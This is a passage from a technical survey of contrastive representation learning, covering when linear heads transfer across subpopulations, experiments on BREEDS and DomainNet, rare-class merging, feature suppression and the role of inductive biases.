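| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 86% |

The scores shrink, but only their relative size affects the predictions. A larger $t$ suppresses the mixed direction faster than the class direction, so photos have almost the same margin as sketches. When α is smaller than γ, the order of the two eigenvalues reverses and every photo score becomes negative, which no choice of $t$ can correct.

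### Why the head imitates a random walk

An irregular graph has no clean class and mixed directions, so the proof must compute the scores another way. Suppose for simplicity that all images have the same total edge weight. The score of image $x$ for class $i$ is then proportional to the sum of the entries of $(FF^\top)^t$ that link $x$ to images in $S_i$. If the encoder kept every feature, $FF^\top$ would equal $\bar A$, and the sum would be over entries of $\bar A^t$.

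The entry of $\bar A^t$ for $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that a random walk starting at $x$ is at $x'$ after $t$ steps. Each step follows an edge chosen with probability proportional to its weight. PFA therefore picks the source class where a $t$-step walk is most likely to end. A walk from a Bulldog should reach the Brittanys more often than the Persians, because Bulldogs are better connected to Brittanys.

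Setting $t=1$ may not be enough because a real encoder keeps far fewer features than there are images. The error in approximating $\bar A$ by $FF^\top$ is the largest eigenvalue that the encoder discards, written $1-\lambda$. This error is a serious problem because the scores depend on connections between groups, which are much weaker than those within groups. Connections between groups could be treated as negligible in the 2021 theorem on linear separability, but transfer depends on comparing two of them.

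Taking powers reduces the error to $(1-\lambda)^t$. If $\lambda$ is 1/3, the error is 0.67 for $t = 1$, 0.44 for $t = 2$ and 0.02 for $t = 10$. Taking the power by multiplying by $\Sigma$ takes little compute, because $\Sigma$ has only as many rows and columns as there are features.

This calculation ignores the possibility that $\bar A$ has large negative eigenvalues. The slightly modified spectral loss used in the theorem avoids them, because its optimal features approximate the average of $\bar A$ and the identity matrix. The corresponding walker stays put half the time.

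### Why too many steps erase the signal

If the graph is connected, a very long walk has about the same chance of being at any given image whether it began at a Bulldog or a Tabby. But the walk can become more likely to be in the wrong class than the right one well before it is that long.

Consider an invented graph in which Bulldogs and Tabbies often appear on similar sofas. At each step, a walker among the Bulldogs moves to the Tabbies with probability 10% and to the Brittanys with probability 1%. A walker among the Tabbies moves to the Bulldogs or to the Persians with probability 10% each. The connections have the same strength in both directions, and there are no others between groups. For a walk that starts at a Bulldog:

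| Steps | At a Brittany | At a Persian | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.0% | Dog |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.0% | Dog |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.6% | Dog |
| 4 | 3.4% | 4.5% | Cat |

Bulldogs have no direct connection to Persians, but their indirect connection through Tabbies is much stronger than their direct connection to Brittanys.

The same reasoning limits $t$ in general. The chance of crossing directly to the correct source group grows roughly like $ts$. Reaching a wrong source group through an intermediate group takes two crossings, each with probability at most ε per step, so the chance of this can grow like $t^2\varepsilon^2/2$. The direct route remains more likely only while $t$ is small compared with $s/\varepsilon^2$, and the theorem allows $t$ up to $s/(8\varepsilon^2)$. To allow even one step, $s$ must be at least $8\varepsilon^2$, which explains the first part of the assumption.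 In the invented graph, $s$ is 0.01 and ε is 0.2, so $8\varepsilon^2$ is 0.32 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### The error bound

If the source images are not overwhelmingly more common than the target images in the unlabelled data, then for any $t$ between 1 and $s/(8\varepsilon^2)$

$$\text{target error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r}{\varepsilon^2\lambda^2}\,e^{-t\lambda/2}$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. More features can only increase λ, so they can only improve the bound. With at least twice as many features as groups, λ is at least of order κ². The reason is that splitting the graph into so many parts would require cutting through some of the groups, and a high κ makes such cuts expensive. Taking $t$ at its upper limit then gives

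$$\text{target error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r}{\varepsilon^2\kappa^4}\exp\!\big(-\Omega(s\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2)\big)$$

where Ω stands for a quantity of at least that order.

The guarantee applies when groups are very well separated. If there are two classes, λ = 1/3, $s$ is half of ε, and we ignore the hidden constant, then the first bound is far above 100% at ε = 0.001, so it guarantees nothing. At ε = 0.0005 the bound is about 6%, but only after 125 steps. The experiments used one or two steps, for which this bound gives no useful guarantee.

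Requiring every target image to have enough connections to the right source group is also strict, because a single Bulldog in an odd pose might have none. A second theorem replaces the minimum and maximum with averages over each group. It assumes that the average connection from $T_i$ to $S_i$ is at least $G$ times any average connection from $T_i$ to another source class, and at least $G\varepsilon^2$. The error is then at most of order $r\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/(G\kappa^8)$ for a suitable $t$. HaoChen and colleagues note that $G$ must be much larger than $r\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ for this bound to be small, even when $\kappa$ is a constant. The bound is also very sensitive to $\kappa$, which is raised to the eighth power. With two classes and $\kappa = 0.5$, again ignoring the constant factor, the bound can fall below 100% only if $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.000016, since $G$ cannot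 exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

### Sufficient conditions are not necessary ones

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for transfer but not necessary, as examples from the clock model show. In the first clock graph, α is only three times γ, not eight times, and $s=0.15$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^2=0.16$. These values violate both parts of the assumption with $c=8$, but a head trained on sketches still classifies every photo correctly.

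Not every target image needs a direct connection to the source. In Shen and colleagues' example with eight images, two target images had none, so $s$ was zero, but contrastive training still placed them correctly through their connections to other target images.

The argument requires some path, direct or indirect, from the target images to the source images. If a set of Bulldog images has no connections to any other images, the ideal encoder places it at right angles to all source images. Each class then gets a score of zero, and the head has no basis for choosing. The theorem with averages needs κ because an average could be adequate even if some of the Bulldogs were completely isolated.

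In the symmetric four-group model, a class-mean head on all four features transfers if and only if α > γ. In a general graph, comparing these two direct connections does not always determine whether the head transfers, because indirect routes can help or hurt, as the sofa example shows.

### PFA on BREEDS

HaoChen and colleagues tested PFA on Living-17 and Entity-30. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 with the spectral contrastive loss for 800 epochs and used the 1,024 outputs of its projection head as features. They compared PFA with an ordinary logistic-regression probe on these features, using only source labels.

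| Head | Target accuracy on Living-17 | Target accuracy on Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| PFA, $t=1$ | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| PFA, $t=2$ | 72.0% | 65.1% |

Changing only the head raised target accuracy by 17.3 points on Living-17 and 18.7 points on Entity-30. The features already supported a much better linear classifier, which could be found without target labels, so much of the probe's failure was not due to missing information in the representation.

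Replacing the logistic regression probe with class means ($t=1$) accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on Living-17 and 85% on Entity-30. Preconditioning added another 4.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The theory explains why preconditioning should help, but it offers less explanation for why the probe did so much worse than class means. The lack of a penalty on the probe's large weights may have contributed. Such a penalty would also have made the head rely more on high-variance directions, so it might have closed part of the gap.

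The class-mean head was less accurate than the probe on the source groups, so anyone choosing between them by source accuracy would have picked the probe, which transfers worse. The choice of $t$ poses a similar problem, because the theoretical limit depends on $s$ and ε, which nobody can measure directly for photographs. HaoChen and colleagues reported no error bars, though gains of this size are unlikely to be noise.

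Shen and colleagues trained a linear probe for Entity-30 on frozen features from SwAV, a pre-training method that matches two augmentations through their cluster assignments. The probe reached 62.0% on the target, about 16 points above the probe on spectral features and only 3 points below the best PFA result. The encoders and layers were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the head, but it suggests that PFA's advantage could be much smaller on features where an ordinary probe already transfers well.

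### Estimating connections between real groups

To test the theory more directly, Shen and colleagues estimated the connections between groups by training classifiers to tell them apart, which is harder when their augmented images often look alike. For a pair such as clock photos and clock sketches, they trained a classifier to predict which group an augmented image came from and used its test error as the estimate. An error near 0% means almost no overlap, and 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing. They estimated α by averaging the error over pairs that differ only in attribute, and estimated β and γ in the same way.

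They trained some of these classifiers from scratch on the images. They made others by fine-tuning CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, or by fitting linear classifiers on SwAV features.

| Dataset | Classifier | α | β | γ | α/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | From scratch | 36.6% | 21.4% | 19.6% | 1.9 |
| Living-17 | On SwAV features | 12.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 10.1 |
| DomainNet | From scratch | 27.4% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 1.1 |
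| DomainNet | Fine-tuned CLIP | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 8.5 |
| DomainNet | On SwAV features | 7.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 |

γ is the smallest of the three in every row, as the theory requires. The sizes are much less stable. On DomainNet, α is 1.1 times γ according to one kind of classifier and 8.5 times according to another. Shen and colleagues treat the numbers as relative estimates, partly because the classifiers trained from scratch had few images to learn from and probably made errors for that reason as well. The rows for SwAV features are also weaker evidence about the graph, because contrastive training has already shaped those features.

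The table reports error rates, not shares of edge weight, so it can't be used to check whether α exceeds γ by the factor of eight in the theorem. It also leaves unclear whether Cai and colleagues' condition holds on DomainNet, because α is smaller than β with classifiers trained from scratch but larger with CLIP. Shen and colleagues suggest that captions may describe an image's content more than its style, which would make classes easier for CLIP to distinguish.

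### Whether the connections predict accuracy

If the theory is right, target accuracy should be higher where α/γ and β/γ are larger. Shen and colleagues tested this on the 12 source-target combinations of DomainNet by fitting

$$\text{target accuracy}\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{w_2}$$

Some styles are harder to classify than others, so the formula predicts the improvement over the worst source for the same target instead of the raw accuracy. The best-fitting exponents were $w_1=14.9$ and $w_2=2.7$, and the formula accounted for 78% of the variation (R² = 0.78). The R² was 0.79 for MoCo-V2 and 0.60 for MoCo-V3, two other contrastive methods. It averaged only 0.21 for DANN and SENTRY, a method that trains on its own predictions for target images. The ratios therefore seem to reflect something particular to contrastive pre-training and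 not just how similar two styles are.

The individual results are more mixed. The table shows SwAV's target accuracy for each combination and, in brackets, α/γ from the classifiers trained from scratch.

| Target | Best source | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Paintings, 67.1% (1.20) | Clipart, 57.1% (1.09) | Sketches, 55.5% (1.05) |
| Paintings | Photos, 54.6% (1.20) | Sketches, 35.0% (1.05) | Clipart, 25.1% (1.04) |
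| Clipart | Photos, 53.3% (1.09) | Sketches, 40.6% (1.09) | Paintings, 33.0% (1.04) |
| Sketches | Photos, 43.8% (1.05) | Paintings, 39.6% (1.05) | Clipart, 34.3% (1.09) |

A higher ratio goes with higher accuracy for the first three targets, but the order is reversed for sketches. The estimates of α and γ are the same in both directions between two styles, so the 12 combinations contain only six different values of α/γ, all between 1.04 and 1.20. With an exponent of 14.9, a 5% increase in the ratio doubles the predicted value, so small errors in the estimates could change the prediction a lot. An R² of 0.78 from two fitted exponents and so few distinct ratios is encouraging but not strong evidence.

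Shen and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by pruning the pre-training data. They trained classifiers to tell source from target images in Living-17, then pre-trained an encoder only on the images classified most confidently, which should connect source and target the least. For comparison, they pre-trained on random subsets of the same size and on the images classified least confidently. At all five subset sizes, the most confidently classified images gave the lowest target accuracy, 4 to 16 points below the random subsets.

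This is the best evidence that the connections themselves matter, because the number of images stayed the same. However, it covers only the four of the 17 classes where a classifier could tell source from target with more than 70% accuracy. The confidently classified images may also differ in other ways that could reduce accuracy, such as being less varied.

### A theory of probes and experiments with fine-tuning

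Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on DomainNet and Living-17, so the accuracies used to compute the R² of 0.78 come from encoders that changed after contrastive training. Good features before fine-tuning presumably help afterwards, but the theorem applies only to a frozen encoder.

They used a linear probe in two cases. They chose it for Entity-30 because that dataset has 300,000 images, and it reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the best of the other adaptation methods they ran. They also used a probe on SimCLR features to transfer from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two small-image datasets that share nine classes. It reached 75.4%, about the same as the 75.3% that DIRT-T's developers had reported for that specialised adaptation method.

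On Entity-30, target accuracy also depended on which images the encoder had trained on. With only source images in pre-training, the SwAV probe classified 52.3% of target images correctly, about as many as a network trained on source labels from the start (52.7%). With only target images, it classified 60.3% correctly, nearly as many as with both. The theorem does not apply to an encoder that has never trained on source images, so the target-only result is another case of transfer without the assumed conditions.

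### Class and attribute directions

In the clock example, the head for sketches and the head for photos are identical, and both are at right angles to the direction that separates sketches from photos. Shen and colleagues checked whether SwAV features have the same structure. They fitted one linear classifier to predict class on the source, another to predict class on the target (using target labels only for this check), and a third to tell source from target. They computed the cosine similarities between the classifiers' weights.

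| | Source class and target class | Source class and attribute | Target class and attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.397 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| DomainNet | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The class and attribute directions are almost perpendicular, as nearly all pairs of directions are in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of a standard ResNet-50 have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018. The result means that the attribute direction is no more aligned with the classes than a random direction would be, which is what transfer requires.

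The similarity between source and target heads is more informative. It is at least ten times what chance would give, so the same directions carry some class information in both groups, but it is far below the clock example's value of 1. The average cosine of 0.187 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so the weights fitted on one style differ greatly from those fitted on another. Fine-tuning on DomainNet raised the average to 0.264 and left the attribute direction nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuned results can therefore overstate how well a probe on the original features would transfer.

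### When class means move

Another way to predict failure may be to measure how far each class's average representation moves between training and test. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-34 contrastively on CIFAR-10 and computed the mean representation of each class. They applied the resulting class-mean head to CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of image with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average distance between the original and corrupted class means grew.

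In a second test, Alvandi and Rezaei used a SimCLR encoder and treated its pre-training data as unknown. They grouped CIFAR-10 representations into ten clusters without labels, matched the clusters to the classes, and used the cluster averages as the class means. Accuracy was again lower when the shifts were larger.

Most of these tests use corrupted images rather than new subpopulations. Blurring a photo of a dog moves its representation but doesn't change the dog's breed. The encoder in the first test had also never trained on corrupted images, so the theorems about connections do not apply to it. Another small test used PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On two-class tasks, a linear head on contrastive features was 81.5% accurate for photos, which had shifted least, and 66.4% accurate for sketches, which had shifted most. On the full seven-class task, however,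 accuracy was higher for cartoons (50.0%) than for photos (31.3%), even though the cartoons had shifted further.

Subpopulation transfer also depends on the direction of the shift, not just its distance. In the first clock example, the class means move by 1.55 between sketches and photos, more than the distance between the two classes. Accuracy remains 100% because both classes move by the same amount in the same direction, so the difference between their scores stays the same. In Alvandi and Rezaei's analysis, the term for the shift depends on the difference between the two classes' movements, so it is zero when they move together. But their experiments measured only the average length of the movements, which cannot distinguish a harmless common shift from one that pushes a class across the boundary.

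## Groups and features that contrastive training merges or drops

PFA raised target accuracy on Living-17 by 17 points because the encoder's output already contained the information needed for linear classification. No head can help if the encoder gives two groups almost the same representation or drops the feature that distinguishes them. The encoder can merge groups that are rare in the pre-training data and drop features that compete with features that are easier to learn.

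### Rare classes move towards similar ones

In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR encoders on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class kept only 50 images (1%). They compared them with encoders trained on the full dataset, where all ten classes are equally common.

Let $D(l,m)$ be the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of one image from class $l$ and one from class $m$. If $l$ is the class with few images, the measure is the ratio

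$$\mathrm{RH}(l,m)=\frac{D_{\text{rare}}(l,m)}{D_{\text{balanced}}(l,m)}$$

A ratio below 1 means that rarity has brought the two classes closer together. For automobiles and trucks, the ratio was 0.78 when automobiles were rare and 0.83 when trucks were. Deer and horses had ratios of 0.85 and 0.95, and aeroplanes and ships 0.89 and 0.94, depending on which of the two was rare. These ratios may understate the change, because automobiles also differ from each other, so the ratio would stay above zero even if automobiles and trucks merged completely.

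SimSiam, a related method that uses no negative pairs, gave similar results, so a shortage of automobiles among the negatives can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a small group merges with a large one

Maity and colleagues explain the merging with a stochastic block model like the one Shen and colleagues use, but with groups of different sizes. They ignore the neural network and let each image have any representation of length 1. Their simulation has three groups, and only the first two are connected to each other.

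| Images in group 1 | Cosine, groups 1 and 2 | Cosine, groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | −0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −1.00 |

As the first group shrinks, it moves towards the group it is connected to, while the two large groups move to opposite sides of the sphere.

Their theorem describes the limit of many images. Let $\pi_k$ be group $k$'s share of the data and $A_{kl}$ the probability of an edge between an image in group $k$ and one in group $l$. All images in group $k$ then have the same representation $h_k$, and these vectors minimise

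$$-\sum_k \pi_k \sum_l \frac{\pi_l A_{kl}}{\sum_m \pi_m A_{km}}\cdot\frac{h_k^\top h_l}{\tau}\;+\;\sum_k \pi_k \log \sum_l \pi_l\, e^{h_k^\top h_l/\tau}$$

The fraction in the first term is the share of group $k$'s edges that lead to group $l$, and it depends on group size. Suppose that, in two connected groups, two images have an edge with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.2 if they are in different groups. With equal sizes, 20% of the first group's edges lead to the second. If the first group shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, the share rises to 80%, because each of its images has fewer images in its own group to connect to. Most of the first group's positive pairs then pull its representations towards those of the larger group.

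When the edge probability between the first two groups is 0.4, their representations become identical once the first group makes up less than about 1.6% of the data, so no linear or nonlinear head can separate them. When the probability is 0.1, the cosine between their representations stays below zero even with the first group that small. Rarity therefore harms a group only if it is strongly connected to another group.

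The model probably exaggerates the effect for SimCLR, because the model's edges join different images, so larger groups receive more edges. In SimCLR, both images in a positive pair come from the same photograph, however rare its class is. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, automobiles made up about 0.1% of the data, far below the model's threshold for complete merging, but their distance from trucks fell by only 22%.

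The CIFAR-10 experiment also made a whole class rare, whereas in Waterbirds the rare groups are combinations of class and background. By the same reasoning, waterbirds on land could merge with landbirds on land if crops of the background often look alike. Maity and colleagues studied a comparable case in text by contrastively training the language model BERT on about 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They then compared distances between groups defined by occupation and gender. Female attorneys were slightly closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys (the ratio of the two distances was 0.94), and the ratio for female surgeons and dentists was 0.95.

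These ratios alone do not establish that linear transfer will fail. In the first clock example, clock sketches were also closer to butterfly sketches than to clock photos, but the head trained on sketches classified every photo correctly. The biographies are also imbalanced to begin with, so there was no encoder trained on balanced data to compare with.

### How much of the error comes from the encoder

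When a class is rare, the encoder and the head may both lack examples of it. Maity and colleagues separated the effects of these two shortages with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step (here the representation) and a part that does not. For each rare class they compared three classifiers. The table shows how much more often each one mistook automobiles for trucks.

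| Encoder's training data | Head's training data | Increase in automobiles called trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | (baseline) |
| 1% of automobiles | Balanced | 6.2 points |
| 1% of automobiles | 1% of automobiles | 79.8 points |

Most of the accuracy loss came from the head, which was trained on only seven or eight labelled automobiles in the last row. Balancing the labels removed most of the loss, but the changed encoder still reduced accuracy on the rare class by between 7.9 and 15.5 points for the six vehicle and animal classes above, with the largest drop for deer.

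The split depends on which of the two changes comes first. Maity and colleagues did not combine a balanced encoder with an imbalanced head, so the remaining 73.6 points include any extra harm that arises only when both are imbalanced.

They also tried boosted contrastive learning, which is designed for imbalanced data and does not need group labels. It raised the automobile–truck ratio from 0.78 to 0.83, and from 0.83 to 0.90 when trucks were rare. The encoder still reduced accuracy by 5.3 points on automobiles and 3.7 points on trucks.

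### Easy features can displace harder ones

Groups can also merge when all of them are common. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) analyses two forms of this problem and traces both to simplicity bias, gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions.

The first form, class collapse, affects supervised contrastive learning, in which positive pairs are images with the same label. If Brittanys and Bulldogs are both labelled "dog", the loss is lower when they have the same representation. An encoder could map all the training dogs to one point and still distinguish breeds in new images, but the paper proves that in a simplified model, the solution with the smallest weights loses the subclasses. Gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

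The experiment used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader classes of five each. It measured how well a classifier could recover the subclasses from a representation learned with supervised contrastive training. Accuracy rose at first but later fell, so the encoder learned subclass features and then lost them. The paper also explains theoretically why combining the supervised and unsupervised losses produces better representations.

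The second form, feature suppression, affects unsupervised contrastive learning. An encoder can lower the loss with any feature that two augmented versions of an image share and most negatives lack, even if the feature is unrelated to the class. Chen, Luo and Li studied this with artificial datasets in which they could control the competing features. In their RandBit tests, each image carries random bits that augmentation leaves unchanged. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values, so even in SimCLR's largest batches of 8,192 photographs, only about one image in eight would have any negative with the same bits. An encoder could therefore nearly always identify the other augmented version of an image from the bits alone.

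*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* recommends larger representations and better augmentations. In its RandBit experiments, accuracy depended on representation size.

The clock example shows how an encoder with too few features can lose the class direction. Suppose each picture also has a red or blue border, independent of its content, and the colour differs in only 2.5% of positive pairs. The border direction then has an eigenvalue of 0.95. The five largest eigenvalues of the enlarged graph are 1.00, 0.95, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.50, and the class direction has the fifth. An encoder with three features would keep only the constant, the border and the style, while one with five would also keep the class direction. The three-feature encoder would have no information about whether a picture shows a clock or a butterfly, so labels for all the groups would not help.

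Natural features can compete in the same way. Li (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, describes contrastive encoders that learned the background object in moving-digit images but not the digit. On FairFace, a dataset of faces, the encoders mainly encoded ethnicity and only partly encoded attributes such as age and gender.

### Whether unsupervised training also collapses classes

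More recent work suggests that supervised and unsupervised contrastive learning are closer than they appear. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared an unsupervised loss with a version that leaves out negatives from the same class. For $C$ equally common classes, the two losses differ by at most

$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

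This is about 0.007 for 1,000 classes but 2.1 for two, because with many classes, few of the negatives belong to the image's own class, so removing them changes little. At the minimum of the supervised version, all images of a class have the same representation, so a single "dog" class would merge every breed.

This does not show that ordinary contrastive training merges them. The bound applies to any labelling of the images, including by breed or at random, as long as no label is too common, so it cannot be used to predict whether the encoder will group images by class, breed or something else.

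Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained encoders with supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses, using the same starting weights and batches, in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. The weights drifted apart, but the representations remained similar, especially with many classes and high temperatures. This makes it plausible that self-supervised training also loses some subclass detail, though representations could be similar over a whole dataset even if a few rare groups were lost.

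### What if augmentations never overlap?

Explanations based on the positive-pair graph work only if augmentations connect different images. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that such connections may be too rare in practice. If so, the loss alone cannot explain why the features are useful, and part of the reason must be inductive bias, the kinds of solution that a network and its training algorithm favour.

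Suppose no two photographs share any augmented image, and an encoder with a low loss places all dogs on one side and all cats on the other. Now shuffle the photographs among these positions, moving each one together with all its augmentations. Positive pairs stay together and the set of positions is the same, so the loss is unchanged. But dogs and cats are now mixed at random. For $N$ equally common images, two balanced classes and $k$ features, Saunshi and colleagues prove that some encoder with an equal or lower loss has a linear classification error of at least

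$$\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log N}{N}}\right)$$

When there are far more images than features, this is close to guessing. The graph consists of $N$ separate pieces, each with an eigenvalue of 1, so the top $k$ eigenvectors are not unique. Any guarantee that uses only the augmentations and the value of the loss must also hold for the shuffled encoder.

One example uses lists of numbers, each 1 or −1. The first few numbers determine the class, and augmentation multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves the signs, so every augmented list can still be matched to its original, and augmented versions of different lists do not overlap.

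| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the worst loss but the best accuracy of the three trained encoders. Its output changes in proportion to each number it uses, so it can keep positive pairs together only by ignoring the numbers that augmentation shrinks. The neural network is flexible enough to use the signs of those numbers, and the loss does not penalize this.

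### Testing the objection on photographs

To measure overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR-10 class to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images an augmented image came from. Average accuracy on new augmentations was above 99.5%.

However, the positive-pair graph covers all images that could occur, so the theory does not require training images to overlap. In their conference talk slides, Saunshi and colleagues said it was still an open question whether images overlap in the full population.

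Another experiment avoids this problem by deliberately removing overlap. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom "hash" pixels to each image, which identify it even after augmentation. They then trained a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on these images. The transformer and the Mixer, which both divide an image into patches, reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their features were almost useless for classification. The ResNet largely made little use of the added pixels, and its features still worked well. Contrastive learning can therefore succeed without overlap, depending on the network.

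Saunshi and colleagues found that the difference between networks was small with SimCLR's usual augmentations and grew when they removed cropping and flipping. They also deliberately trained a slightly modified ResNet to have a low contrastive loss and poor accuracy with the usual augmentations. These augmentations therefore don't rule out such solutions, although ordinary training does not seem to find them.

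In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion about the geometry of representations. They assume that hidden factors generate each image. Contrastive training can recover the distances between images in terms of those factors only if an image's positive partners can cover the factors' whole range. If augmentations always leave some factor unchanged, a representation that distorts these distances can have a strictly lower loss than any that preserves them. They propose a corrected loss that faithful representations minimize, though distorted ones may minimize it too. Their CIFAR-10 experiments were consistent with the prediction that the network's design matters more when augmentations are less varied.

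### Limited networks can preserve clusters

Two theories rely on a limit on what the network can compute, rather than on overlap between the augmentations of different images. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, study encoders whose features are all 1 or −1. They assume that if a feature the network can compute splits a cluster, such as images of dogs, it also gives different values to at least one dog image and an augmentation of that image. They call such augmentations intertwined, and the assumption can hold even if no two dog images share an augmentation.

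If the network can also spread the clusters evenly over the possible outputs, every solution with the lowest InfoNCE loss spreads them this way and keeps each cluster together. The proof works for any number of negatives, whereas many earlier results needed infinitely many. Without the limit on the network, some datasets have a lowest-loss solution with an error of at least 50% on some task, whatever the head.

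The positive result does not guarantee that a linear probe will work, because the head in the theorem is a small neural network. Even if every cluster stays intact, the clusters can still have the flipped layout, in which no single line separates dogs from cats.

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) respond to Saunshi and colleagues by extending the graph theory to account for what the network can represent. A graph may contain a huge number of separate clusters, most of which the network cannot distinguish. HaoChen and Ma define minimal implementable clusters as those that the network can represent but cannot split further without separating many positive pairs. Let $a$ be the probability that a positive pair crosses between these clusters, and let $b$ measure how strongly each cluster holds together against any split the network could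 make. If the clusters are equally large and $a$ is small, some linear head has an error of at most about $a/b$.

The encoder then needs only one feature per implementable cluster, or fewer if the clusters have a regular structure. In a version of the example where inputs are lists of 100 numbers, suppose augmentation leaves 10 of the numbers unchanged and one of those 10 determines the class. With a linear encoder, 10 features are enough for a head to classify perfectly. But an unrestricted encoder can reach the lowest loss and still fail, even with as many as $2^{99}$ features.

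HaoChen and Ma tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They estimated how far apart positive pairs end up when a network has to produce $m$ independent features, which is roughly equivalent to dividing the images into $m$ parts.

| Network | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.131 | 0.224 | 0.521 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.053 | 0.163 | 0.459 |
| Vision transformer | 0.072 | 0.168 | 0.389 |

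The networks kept positive pairs fairly close when producing ten features, but not when producing 300. This fits the theory but does not establish a limit on what the networks can compute, because each value comes from the best encoder that training found, and a better one might exist. Saunshi and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned to separate 5,000 images within a single class, although those were training images and HaoChen and Ma measured their values on test images. The limit may therefore have more to do with what networks learn and generalise than with their capacity.

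HaoChen and Ma note that their theory requires a specific number of features, because a limited network given more may learn some wrong features and omit some of the right ones. The theory also uses a spectral-type loss. It covers the network's architecture but not the optimiser, although a weight penalty alone improved the small network in Saunshi and colleagues' example by 15 points.

Both theories concern the best head for the whole population, so they show that a good head exists but not that training on source labels would find it. They also suggest how a head might transfer without connections between source and target. If a network cannot separate Bulldogs from Brittanys without also separating images from their own augmentations, it must represent the two breeds similarly, and a head trained on Brittanys should work on Bulldogs. This might help explain why Shen and colleagues' encoder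 transferred well on Entity-30 after pre-training on target images alone. But the same limitation could just as easily make a network unable to separate Bulldogs from Tabbies.

### SimCLR and spectral training keep different features

The contrastive loss also affects which features a model learns. *What Contrastive Learning Learns Beyond Class-wise Features?*, a 2023 workshop paper, compares SimCLR with spectral contrastive learning. Besides features that distinguish the classes, it identifies subclass features and shared features. SimCLR learned more subclass and shared features than spectral contrastive learning did, and it transferred better to other tasks. A modified method, High-pass Spectral CL, outperformed both methods.

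The spectral loss might lose features that augmentations often disrupt, because those features have small eigenvalues and the loss's ideal encoder shrinks or drops directions with small eigenvalues.

An encoder can transfer better to other tasks without having better linear transferability. A new task usually has its own labels, and a head fitted on them can use any feature the encoder has kept. When a head is fitted on Brittanys and Persians, without labels for Bulldogs, extra features may lower its accuracy on Bulldogs, just as the mixed direction lowers the scores of clock photos. Keeping more subclass features should therefore help when the new groups have labels, but it could make transfer worse when they do not.

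## Spurious correlations and the directions a linear probe prefers

A linear probe can fail even when the encoder has preserved class information and separated every group. If a spurious attribute correlates with the class in the labelled data, the probe can rely on that attribute, and it then misclassifies images where that correlation does not hold. This can happen even with a representation that transfers perfectly to unlabelled groups.

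### Labels for two opposite groups

In the first clock graph (ρ = 0.60, α = 0.15, β = 0.20, γ = 0.05), a head trained on both kinds of sketch classified every photo correctly. If the labels instead cover only clock sketches and butterfly photos, style predicts class perfectly in these two "agreeing" groups, so either style or class fits the labels. In the "conflicting" groups, clock photos and butterfly sketches, style predicts the wrong class. The encoder still trains on unlabelled images of all four groups, so its representation is unchanged.

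A class-mean head now scores an image by its connection to the clock sketches minus its connection to the butterfly photos.

| Image | Connection to clock sketches | Connection to butterfly photos | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Clock |
| Butterfly photo | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 | Butterfly |
| Clock photo | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | Butterfly (wrong) |
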